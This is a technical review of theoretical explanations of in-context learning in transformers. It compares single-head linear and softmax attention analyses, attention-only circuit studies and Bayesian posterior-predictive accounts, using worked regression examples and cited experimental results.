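# Theoretical explanations of in-context learning in transformers: single-head, attention-only and Bayesian approaches compared

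## In-context learning and the three ways of simplifying it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a task from material in its prompt while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay unchanged. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer who wants a translation system collects translated sentences and runs an optimisation procedure that changes the weights until the errors shrink. With in-context learning, the user types a few translated words into the prompt, and the model's next output already reflects them.

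Most large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017, and nobody yet has a complete account of how transformers learn in context. A full model has too many interacting parts to analyze exactly, so theorists simplify it in three ways. Some study a single attention layer, others study transformers without their feedforward layers, and a third group sets the architecture aside and describes the predictions as Bayesian inference, the rule of probability for revising beliefs on evidence. These groups use different models and often different measures of success, so it takes some care to see where they conflict.

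The term "in-context learning" became common with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it with few-shot prompts, which contain K worked examples followed by one unfinished case for the model to complete. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate the format with French words and their English translations (maison → house, chat → cat), followed by "chien →", which the model should complete with "dog". Brown and colleagues usually set K between 10 and 100, as many examples as would fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt.

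It is less clear what the model learned. Worked examples of other trivia questions can hardly supply the answer to a new one, so the seven-point gain presumably comes from showing the model what sort of answer the prompt calls for. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes skill recognition, where the model selects a task it met in training, from skill learning, where it learns a new one from the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined their term to cover both.

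### Two measures

In-context learning can be measured by accuracy on few-shot tasks or by loss on ordinary text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss tends to fall as a text goes on because the model has more context to predict from. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this change as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices did not change their conclusions.

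This second measure includes much that few people would call learning a task, such as reusing a character's name or keeping to the topic. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) accept this breadth. They hold that any kind of sequence in which context non-trivially lowers later loss elicits some in-context learning, including following instructions, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. Most of the theory addresses few-shot learning, which is a rather narrow subset of in-context learning under this definition.

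The choice of measure can change which model components appear to matter for in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled selected components in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One group of components strongly affected few-shot accuracy but not the loss score. Another group did the reverse, although the difference between the two groups' effects on the loss score shrank as models grew. They recommend calling the loss score "token-loss difference" and keeping "in-context learning" for the few-shot ability. Some apparent disagreements between theories are about which of these two quantities needs explaining.

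### Inside a transformer block

A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks (96 in GPT-3). In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each block computes something from this vector and adds the result to it instead of replacing it.

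Write $r_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A block begins with its attention heads, units that let one position read a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Each head multiplies the stream by three matrices from training, which gives every position a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q r_i, \qquad k_i = W_K r_i, \qquad v_i = W_V r_i .$$

Queries and keys settle where information comes from. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the match score is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of these vectors. Standard attention, or softmax attention, exponentiates the scores and normalises them to sum to one:

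$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The values carry the content, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ translates the mixture back into the terms of the residual stream. A block has many heads running side by side. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the attention step as a plain sum over heads, which the block adds to the stream:

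$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} \text{head}_i .$$

Next comes the feedforward layer, often called an MLP. It applies a matrix, then a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, then a second matrix, and again adds the result:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, r_i) .$$

After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Real models also use layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each step, but theorists mostly ignore it.

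The feedforward layer acts on each position separately, so information from the examples earlier in the prompt can reach the query only through attention heads. This is the main reason that theories of in-context learning concentrate on attention. The formulas also help explain how a network can learn with fixed weights. The matrices $W$ stay the same from prompt to prompt, but the network computes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ afresh for each prompt, so the same matrices can carry out quite different operations on the query.

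Much of the theory uses a variant, linear attention, which takes the raw match scores as weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, obtain it from the standard layer by dropping the softmax:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j .$$

The matrices can absorb the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$. Suppose that three positions have scores of 2, 0 and −1. Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, while linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. A softmax head always takes a weighted average of the values, whereas a linear head takes a weighted sum, in which weights can be negative and the total can grow with the number of examples. If every position in the context is repeated once, the softmax output stays the same while the linear output doubles. Linear attention is easier to analyze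 because its output is a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, so theorists can calculate its average error over random prompts exactly.

### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

The Bayesian approach needs none of these matrices. It starts from a set of possible tasks and a prior, which gives the probability of each task before any examples appear. The examples turn the prior into a posterior, the probabilities of the tasks given what the prompt contains:

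$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(\text{examples} \mid \text{task})\; p(\text{task}) .$$

The forecast for a new input $x$ is the posterior predictive, which averages each task's own prediction, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{examples}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(y \mid x, \text{task})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) .$$

When the possible tasks form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) use this form in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*.

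Suppose a prompt labels film reviews "good" or "bad". In 80% of such prompts the labels have their normal meanings, in the other 20% they are swapped, and in both kinds one label in ten is wrong by the prompt's own convention. The prompt then shows a glowing review labelled "bad", which has probability 0.1 under normal labelling and 0.9 under swapped labelling. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the posterior probability of swapped labels is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The posterior predictive probability that another glowing review will be labelled "bad" is then 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. A second glowing review labelled "bad" would raise both probabilities further.

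| Glowing reviews labelled "bad" so far | Posterior probability of swapped labels | Predicted probability that the next glowing review gets "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The last column behaves like a learning curve, although only the evidence changes. The calculation never selects a single task. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) likewise notes, for transformers trained on mixtures of task families, that a Bayesian predictor has no separate stage of recognising the task before solving it, because the posterior weights do both at once. The paper also notes that when the output must be a single number and the penalty is squared error, the best answer is the mean of the posterior predictive.

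### The standard test problem

Theories of in-context learning are hard to check exactly on natural language, because nobody can write down the prior over tasks in a corpus of web text. Garg and colleagues proposed a cleaner setting, which most of the theory has adopted. Each prompt is a list of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule, followed by a query $x$ without its $y$. The experimenter draws the rule's coefficient vector $w$ at random for every prompt, so the network can't memorize the answer and has to work it out from the pairs.

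Garg and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on such prompts, with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. Inputs had 20 dimensions and the rule was exact, $y = w \cdot x$, so 20 examples determine $w$, and least squares, the classical method of fitting a line, recovers it perfectly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memory cannot explain this, because even an oracle that picked the best of the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training for each new prompt would have had an error of about 0.2. In the terms of Mao and colleagues, this is evidence of skill learning, at least within the family of linear rules.

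The version with noise is more useful for comparing theories, because with noise the best prediction no longer passes through the examples exactly. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, define it as

$$y_i = w \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad w \sim N(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

with the inputs also drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prior over tasks is now explicit, and the Bayes-optimal predictor is a textbook method, ridge regression. It chooses the $w$ that minimises

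$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Any proposed mechanism yields a number for each prompt, and researchers can set that number beside the network's output and the ridge answer.

Garg and colleagues fed each $x_i$ and each $y_i$ to the network as separate positions. Mahankali and colleagues, like von Oswald and colleagues in their main construction, join them into a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ and write the query as $(x, 0)$. The network then doesn't have to match each output to its input, which a model reading text would have to do first. A broader objection is that these networks are trained only on in-context regression, whereas a language model acquires in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. In *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute this objection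 to Shen and colleagues, who also found that the weights theorists construct by hand have properties that real models' weights lack.

A one-dimensional example can be worked through by hand. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.6), and the query is $x = 1$. The prior on the slope is $w \sim N(0, 1)$ and the noise variance is 0.25. Fitting the first pair alone gives a slope of 1.0, and fitting the second alone gives 0.8, while the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. The prediction depends on how these three are weighted. Each theory of in-context learning implies a weighting, so the same example can be used to compare them.

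### What each simplification removes

The most drastic simplification keeps only one attention layer with a single head. It removes the other layers and heads, the feedforward layers and, in most of the proofs, the softmax. The remaining model is simple enough that Mahankali and colleagues could prove which weights minimise the training loss on the regression problem. Those weights carry out one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for reducing an error by adjusting coefficients in the direction that lowers it fastest. This is a claim about mechanism, because it identifies the exact algorithm that the best possible network of this shape computes on data of a stated kind. Such a proof does not guarantee that a network with more parts does the same, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their own linear-attention results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

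Attention-only transformers omit the feedforward layers but keep the softmax, multiple heads and the possibility of several layers. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) explains that this makes the residual stream at every layer just the sum of the initial embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues used this property to expand small models into separate paths from input token to output score, which they could interpret one at a time. The resulting claims also concern mechanism, but they identify particular parts of a trained network, such as the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Researchers can test such a claim by removing the head and observing how the model's behavior changes. Elhage and colleagues left out feedforward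 layers largely because they had made much less progress in understanding them than attention heads. They called the omission "a very dramatic simplification" and considered it a major weakness of the work. They had no evidence that feedforward layers are unimportant for in-context learning.

The Bayesian approach ignores the architecture and describes only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. In the idealised version given by Panwar and colleagues, a model with unlimited training data and computing power learns the distribution it trained on, so it completes a prompt by conditioning that distribution on the prompt. Müller and colleagues built a practical method on this idea in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), training transformers on data sampled from a chosen prior so that their outputs approximate the posterior predictive. Tests of the approach compare predictions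 and don't examine the weights. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), for example, computes the posterior predictive after every observed token and checks whether it forecasts a transformer's loss and how the transformer responds to controlled changes in the data. A close match would be compatible with many internal mechanisms, including gradient descent, so it cannot on its own count as evidence for any particular arrangement of attention heads. The approach also isn't limited to transformers. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, the earliest Bayesian account, by Xie and colleagues, appears with experiments on both transformers and LSTMs, an older design that passes information forward one token at a time.

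## One attention layer as a regression algorithm

The most complete results about in-context learning concern a single linear-attention head. Theorists have proved that its best weights carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and have shown that an idealized form of training reaches those weights. Softmax attention is harder to analyze. A single softmax head runs a different algorithm, and approximating the gradient step takes at least two heads.

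### The gradient step, line by line

The claim is that the head's output equals the prediction you would get by fitting a separate small model, with coefficients $w$, to the examples in the prompt. The gradient step updates $w$ and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues found this construction, and Mahankali and colleagues give a particularly simple set of weights for it.

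Each example is one token $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query is the token $(x, 0)$. Let the query and key matrices keep the $x$ part of a token and erase the $y$ part. Let the value matrix do the opposite, erasing $x$ and multiplying $y$ by a constant $\eta$. The head then works with

$$q = (x, 0), \qquad k_i = (x_i, 0), \qquad v_i = (0, \eta y_i).$$

The match score between the query and example $i$ is $q \cdot k_i = x_i \cdot x$. With this score as the weight on $v_i$, the head's output is

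$$\sum_i (x_i \cdot x)\, v_i = \Big(0,\; \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x)\Big),$$

and its last entry is the prediction.

Now take the linear model. Its error on the prompt and the gradient of that error are

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step of size $\eta$ from there gives new coefficients $w_1$ and a prediction for the query:

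$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1 \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x).$$

The head's output is exactly $w_1 \cdot x$ for every prompt. The head computes this without storing $w_1$, by adding up the example outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The step size $\eta$ is part of the value matrix, so training sets it once and it is the same for every prompt.

The version by von Oswald and colleagues is more general because it can start from nonzero coefficients and updates every token in the prompt at the same time. It uses the fact that changing the coefficients by $\Delta w$ has the same effect on the error as keeping them and replacing each $y_i$ with $y_i - \Delta w \cdot x_i$. A head can therefore take the step by editing the $y$ entries. The prompt keeps the same form, so a further layer can take another step.

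A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Akyürek and colleagues, working at the same time, built a gradient step from a chain of layers that included feedforward layers, and von Oswald and colleagues remarked that it was unclear whether training ever finds such weights. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is small enough to compare with a trained layer. They trained one linear-attention layer on noiseless regression prompts, each with a new task and 10 examples of 10-dimensional inputs. The trained layer had the same loss as one gradient step. Its implied linear models were almost identical to those from gradient descent, and the losses still agreed on inputs at a scale not used in training. Interpolating between the trained and constructed weights, after correcting for rescalings that cancel out, also gave a layer with the same loss, which suggests that the two sets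 of weights solve the problem in the same way.

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a much broader hypothesis based on these results, that transformers trained to predict sequences in general learn in context by gradient descent. The relevant experiments on language models come later. The theorems below concern only the regression problem.

### What theorists have proved about trained heads

The optimality theorem of Mahankali and colleagues assumes the noisy regression problem defined earlier, with Gaussian inputs, coefficients and noise, and a fixed number $n$ of examples per prompt. The loss is an average over all possible prompts, as if the training data were unlimited. Every set of weights that minimizes this loss gives the prediction $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$, with the same $\eta$.

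Their proof also explains why gradient descent appears at all. A linear head always predicts with some coefficient vector that depends on the prompt; call it $\hat w_{\text{head}}$. Let $\hat w_{\text{ridge}}$ be the ridge regression solution, which is Bayes-optimal for this problem. Mahankali and colleagues show that the training loss equals

$$\text{constant} + \mathbb{E}\, \lVert \hat w_{\text{head}} - \hat w_{\text{ridge}} \rVert^2 .$$

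So training moves the head towards the Bayesian answer. The head cannot compute that answer exactly, because ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the inputs, $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and a single linear head can compute only low-degree polynomials of the inputs. The gradient step is the closest approximation that it can compute. This step results from the limits of the architecture and the symmetry of the data, not from any reference to gradient descent in the training objective.

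The result changes when some inputs vary more than others. Ahn and colleagues, whose independent work Mahankali and colleagues summarise, proved that the best head then takes a preconditioned step, meaning that a matrix $\Gamma$ rescales the gradient before the update:

$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\, (x_i^\top \Gamma x).$$

The key and query matrices can supply $\Gamma$, because together they determine how the head compares two inputs. Ahn and colleagues kept the prior $w \sim N(0, I)$, while the corresponding theorem of Mahankali and colleagues uses a prior whose covariance is the inverse of the inputs' covariance. Under the prior of Ahn and colleagues, minimising the expected error gives a separate step size for each principal direction of the inputs. A direction with variance $\lambda$ gets

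$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\lambda + \text{total input variance} + \sigma^2}.$$

With 20 examples, noise variance 0.25 and two inputs of variance 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.011 and 0.038. The head uses the smaller step size in the direction where the gradient is typically larger. It learns the input variances from the whole training distribution, so they are the same for every prompt.

Even when the best weights are known, training may not find them, because a network can get stuck elsewhere. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that, for the same kind of model, gradient flow (an idealized training process with infinitely small steps) converges to weights that attain the lowest loss. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* that such convergence proofs for single heads simplify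 the model by merging the key and query matrices into one. The merged model can express the same functions, but its loss surface is easier to analyze than that of a head that trains the two matrices separately.

Together these results explain a learned algorithm unusually fully, but they also show that much of the explanation depends on restricting the model to one linear head. Mahankali and colleagues found that such a head still takes a gradient step for a *linear* model when the training targets are nonlinear. This failure is best discussed alongside feedforward layers.

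### The cost of a fixed step size

Mahankali and colleagues express the best step size as a ratio of two expectations, which can be worked out for standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions. If the head uses step size $\eta$, its expected squared error, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero, is

$$1 - 2n\eta + n(n + d + 1 + \sigma^2)\,\eta^2 .$$

This is smallest at

$$\eta = \frac{1}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2}.$$

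In the earlier example, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 1.0) and (2, 1.6), the query is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Here $n = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the best step size is 1/4.25. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$ is 1.0 × 1 + 1.6 × 2 = 4.2, and the head predicts 4.2/4.25, or about 0.99. Ridge regression divides the same sum by the sum of squared inputs plus the noise variance, which gives 4.2/5.25 = 0.80. Least squares omits the noise variance and gives 4.2/5 = 0.84.

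The linear head and ridge regression differ here only in the denominator. The head's 4.25 comes from the training distribution and is the same for every prompt, whereas ridge regression's 5.25 depends on the inputs in the prompt. The difference is moderate on this prompt, but if the pairs were (3, 3) and (4, 4), which suggest a slope very close to 1, ridge regression would predict 25/25.25 = 0.99 and the head would predict 25/4.25 = 5.9.

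The head uses the same denominator for every prompt. The sum of squares of two standard normal inputs averages 2, but the best fixed denominator is larger, because occasional large inputs make the prediction overshoot badly and squared error gives large misses the most weight. Even with the best denominator, the head's expected error over prompts with two examples and this noise level is 0.53, compared with about 0.23 for ridge regression, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

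More examples help, because the sum of squares varies less from prompt to prompt in relation to its size. With the best step size, the expected error is

$$\frac{d + 1 + \sigma^2}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2},$$

which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. This formula also allows a comparison with the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues. On their noiseless 20-dimensional problem, one optimally sized gradient step would have an error of 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40, against the transformer's 0.02 and 0.0006. A single gradient step is thus an excellent description of a trained one-layer linear model and a poor one of the larger network, even on the regression problem for which the theory was designed.

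### A single softmax head averages the labels

Now put the softmax back and keep the rest of the construction. The keys and queries still read the inputs, multiplied together by some strength $\omega$, and the values still read the outputs, multiplied by some scale $\mu$. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \mu \sum_i a_i y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\omega\, x_i \cdot x}}{\sum_m e^{\omega\, x_m \cdot x}} .$$

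He, Pan and colleagues (*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, 2025) trained one-layer softmax models from random starting weights and found this form in every head, regardless of the number of heads. The formula is a type of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts by averaging known outputs, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. If all inputs have the same length, the weights $a_i$ are those of a Gaussian kernel, which decrease with the squared distance between $x_i$ and $x$.

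When inputs differ in length, the softmax gives more weight to large inputs as well as similar ones. In the two-example prompt with $\omega = 1$, the scores are 1 and 2, which produce weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The first example gets the smaller weight even though its input is the same as the query. The weighted average is 0.27 × 1.0 + 0.73 × 1.6 = 1.44 before multiplication by $\mu$.

With enough examples, a head can fit a line by averaging labels. For standard normal inputs, the softmax-weighted average of the $x_i$ approaches $\omega x$ as the prompt grows, so the weighted average of the labels approaches $\omega\, (w \cdot x)$. Setting $\mu$ near $1/\omega$ undoes the factor $\omega$. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a more general limit of this kind and concludes that one softmax head is one step of gradient descent. In the limit of an infinitely long prompt, the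 head's output does match the direction of that step, but only up to a scale factor that can depend on the query. The theorem doesn't cover the error on prompts of ordinary length, where the choice of $\omega$ matters a good deal.

Chen and colleagues worked out that error for large $n$ and $d$. They scaled the coefficients so that the correct answer has variance 1, and the noise variance is again $\sigma^2$. A small $\omega$ forces a large $\mu$, which amplifies random variation in the average. A large $\omega$ concentrates the attention on a few examples, so the noise in their labels no longer averages out. With $\mu$ near $1/\omega$, the random part of the error is roughly

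$$\frac{e^{\omega^2 d}}{\omega^2} \cdot \frac{1 + \sigma^2}{n},$$

and the minimum is at $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$. The result is $e\,(1 + \sigma^2)\,d/n$, where the corresponding figure for a gradient step is $(1 + \sigma^2)\,d/n$. A single softmax head therefore needs about $e$, or 2.7, times as many examples as the gradient step to reach the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that no other single head whose attention scores ignore the labels does appreciably better in this regime.

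With 5-dimensional inputs, 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1, the single head trained by He et al. had $\omega \approx 0.52$, fairly close to the theoretical prediction of $1/\sqrt 5 \approx 0.45$.

### Two heads of opposite sign

The gradient step reappears when the layer has a second softmax head. To see how, suppose $\omega$ is small and write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of the inputs and outputs in the prompt. Since $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for small $s$, the attention weights are approximately

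$$a_i \approx \frac1n \Big[ 1 + \omega\, (x_i - \bar x) \cdot x \Big],$$

which makes the weighted average of the labels

$$A(\omega) \approx \bar y + \frac{\omega}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (x_i - \bar x) \cdot x .$$

The second term looks like a gradient step. The first term, $\bar y$, does not depend on the query, and it is much larger than the second when $\omega$ is small. A single head cannot remove this unwanted term because its attention weights are all positive and sum to one.

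A second head can. Give it the strength $-\omega$, so that it attends most to the inputs that match the query *least*, and subtract its output from that of the first head. Both contain $\bar y$, which cancels, while the useful terms have opposite signs and add up:

$$\hat y = \mu\, \big[ A(\omega) - A(-\omega) \big] \approx \frac{2 \mu \omega}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (x_i - \bar x) \cdot x .$$

This is one step of gradient descent on inputs with their average subtracted, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. Terms proportional to $\omega^2$ also cancel, so the approximation is better than the derivation might suggest. In the two-example prompt with $\omega = 0.1$, the heads give weighted averages of 1.315 and 1.285. Both are close to the mean label, 1.3, and only their difference, 0.030, is useful for prediction.

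He and colleagues' two-head model learned this arrangement from random initial weights. Its heads ended up with strengths of about +0.13 and −0.13 and output scales of about +3.5 and −3.5. The product $2\mu\omega$, which acts as the step size, was 0.887, close to the optimum of 0.879 predicted by their theory. In a four-head model, two negative heads together offset one positive head, and the fourth head shrank almost to zero. This model's predictions were practically the same as the two-head model's. When the researchers replaced the exponential in the softmax with other functions that are close to linear near zero, positive and negative heads appeared again, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01.

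This proof is weaker than the one for linear attention. He et al. show that debiased gradient descent is optimal for an approximation to the loss, and only among models whose heads all have strengths of the same magnitude. They acknowledge that they have not proved optimality for the true loss, though the experiments make it plausible.

Centring also loses about one example's worth of information, which matters little with 40 examples but a lot with two. In the small two-example prompt, centring reduces $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from 4.2 to 0.3. The best fixed step size for centred inputs is 1/3.25, so a pair of heads in the small-$\omega$ limit would predict 0.09. The Bayesian answer is 0.80, and the linear head's prediction of 0.99 is much closer to it.

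### How much extra heads help

The formulas of He and colleagues predict that a second head cuts the error in their setting from about 0.27 to 0.12, excluding the noise in the query's own label, and that further heads make no difference. Their trained models showed the same pattern. Studies of other settings report larger gaps between single-head and multi-head attention, for different reasons that need to be considered separately.

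Chen and colleagues studied what they call multi-task regression, in which each example in the prompt has several outputs, and each output depends on its own block of inputs through its own coefficients. A single head must use the same attention weights for all outputs, while the heads in a multi-head layer can each specialise. They proved that with as many heads as tasks, training assigns one head to each task, and the best single head has $H$ times the error of the multi-head layer, where $H$ is the number of heads. Which head learns which task depends on the starting weights, because a head that begins with a slight advantage on a task strengthens that advantage during a slow warm-up phase. The loss then drops abruptly.

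This factor of $H$ applies only to problems that split into tasks in this way, so it does not imply that eight heads solve a single regression problem eight times better than one. The proof by Chen and colleagues starts every head with identical key and query weights, which makes the strength $\omega$ a square that cannot become negative. This rules out the useful pair of opposite heads. Each head in their proof becomes an optimal kernel regressor for its own task, and the extra factor of $e$ remains.

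Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, studied single-output regression without noise. They proved that the errors of single-head and multi-head softmax attention both fall in inverse proportion to the number of examples, with a smaller constant for multi-head attention. They explain this advantage by showing that combining heads lets some examples contribute negatively, which fits the calculation above. They then trained transformers on 5-dimensional inputs, using a modified version of Garg and colleagues' code. The total width of the heads was fixed, so adding heads made each one narrower.

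| Number of heads | Error at total width 64 | Error at total width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 64 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| 256 | not possible | 0.005 |

At width 64, going from one head to eight reduced the error by a factor of about 25. Performance got worse once each head was narrower than the 5 dimensions of the input, since it could no longer compare whole inputs. A factor of 25 is far more than the factor of $e$ that separates one softmax head from a gradient step, so the trained networks probably used their heads for more than the one-step algorithm. The experiment is good evidence that several heads work better than one, but weaker evidence for any specific explanation.

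Another test by Cui and colleagues fits the account of opposite heads fairly well. They took models trained on ordinary prompts and gave them prompts whose examples all lay close to the query. These prompts should be easier, because the examples' labels are almost the answer. But when the inputs were scattered around the query with a standard deviation of 0.1, the single-head model had an error of 0.39 and the 16-head model an error of 1.23, worse than always answering zero. Debiased gradient descent would fail in much the same way. If every input is close to the average input, subtracting the average leaves almost nothing to predict from, and the output falls towards zero. A single head instead averages labels that are all roughly right, then multiplies by a scale $\mu$ that is too large for these prompts. When the researchers also trained on nearby examples, both models had errors of 0.001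 or less.

### Prompts longer than those in training

Softmax attention has a practical advantage over linear attention when the number of examples changes. A linear head adds up one term per example, and its fixed step size is right only for the prompt length used in training. If He and colleagues' linear model, trained on prompts of 40 examples, receives 100, the sum becomes two and a half times as large and the average prediction is roughly twice the correct value.

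He and colleagues tested models trained at this length on prompts of 10 to 100 examples. Beyond 40 examples, the error of linear attention began to rise, while those of the softmax models kept falling, with one head or several. The softmax divides by the sum of its own weights, which at small $\omega$ is close to dividing by the actual number of examples. Chen and colleagues proved a matching result for their multi-task setting. A model trained on prompts of length $n$ and tested at length $n'$ has extra error of order $(d/n - d/n')^2$, which is small whenever both prompts are long compared with the dimension.

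Dividing linear attention's output by the number of examples in the prompt would fix much of its problem. In that sense, the failure comes from missing normalisation, and we can learn little from it about gradient descent itself. It still matters for the theory because real transformers normalise, so anyone who judged them by the linear model would wrongly expect them to break on long prompts.

### When the prior is not centred on zero

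All the theorems so far assume that the coefficients $w$ are zero on average. This is convenient because gradient descent in the construction also starts from zero. Suppose instead that the tasks cluster around some typical coefficient vector $w_0$. A sensible learner would start there, and one gradient step would give

$$\hat y = w_0 \cdot x + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)(x_i \cdot x).$$

The linear head approximates the first term poorly when the prompt has few or no examples. Its output is a sum over examples, so with an empty prompt it must predict zero, although the best guess is $w_0 \cdot x$. With a few examples, it can estimate this term from their inputs, but only imprecisely.

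Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* that a nonzero prior mean breaks the equivalence between linear attention and a gradient step, and leaves an error that more heads cannot remove. (They are not the Xie and colleagues of the early Bayesian account.) Adding heads helps only up to $d + 1$, because the layer can then express everything that linear heads of this kind can.

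Changing the query token $(x, 0)$ solves this problem. Its second entry is effectively the model's initial guess, which the standard setup fixes at zero. If the entry is $w_0 \cdot x$ instead, a single linear head again reproduces the gradient step. Xie and colleagues therefore add a trainable vector that fills in this entry, so that the model can learn the prior mean during training. Von Oswald and colleagues had similarly allowed for a nonzero start by writing an initial prediction into the query token, but they set it to about zero in their experiments.

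In the two-example prompt, let the prior on the slope have mean 1 instead of 0. The initial guess is then 1, and the two examples differ from its predictions by 0 and −0.4. One step of size 1/4.25 changes the prediction to 1 − 0.8/4.25 = 0.81, while the Bayesian answer is 1 − 0.8/5.25 = 0.85. Starting from the prior mean makes the fixed step size less harmful here because the step corrects only a small error.

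A feedforward layer may be another way to supply the starting point. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) notes that constructions with purely linear transformers started from zero, while an earlier paper showed that one attention layer with a feedforward layer can take a gradient step from a nonzero point. If so, the zero start is a limitation of purely linear transformers that a full transformer block need not have.

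### When the examples depend on one another

The theorems also assume that the examples in a prompt are independent, which is rarely true of text. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, relaxed this assumption for linear attention. They describe the correlations between the inputs at different positions by a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal entries average 1, and summarise their overall strength in one number, $k_2 = \operatorname{tr}(K^2)/n$. Independent inputs have $k_2 = 1$, and correlations make it larger. When the query is independent of the examples, $n$ correlated examples are worth as much as

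$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1 + \sigma^2}{k_2 + \sigma^2}\; n$$

independent ones, where $\sigma^2$ is again the variance of the label noise.

Suppose every input occurs twice in the prompt, each time with independent noise in its label. Then $k_2 = 2$. Without noise, the second copy adds no information, and the formula gives $n_{\text{eff}} = n/2$. With a noise variance of 1, it gives $2n/3$, because repeated measurements at the same input help to average out the noise. Surprisingly, a single number is enough to capture the effect of correlated data here, whereas in ordinary regression that effect usually depends on the finer structure of the correlations.

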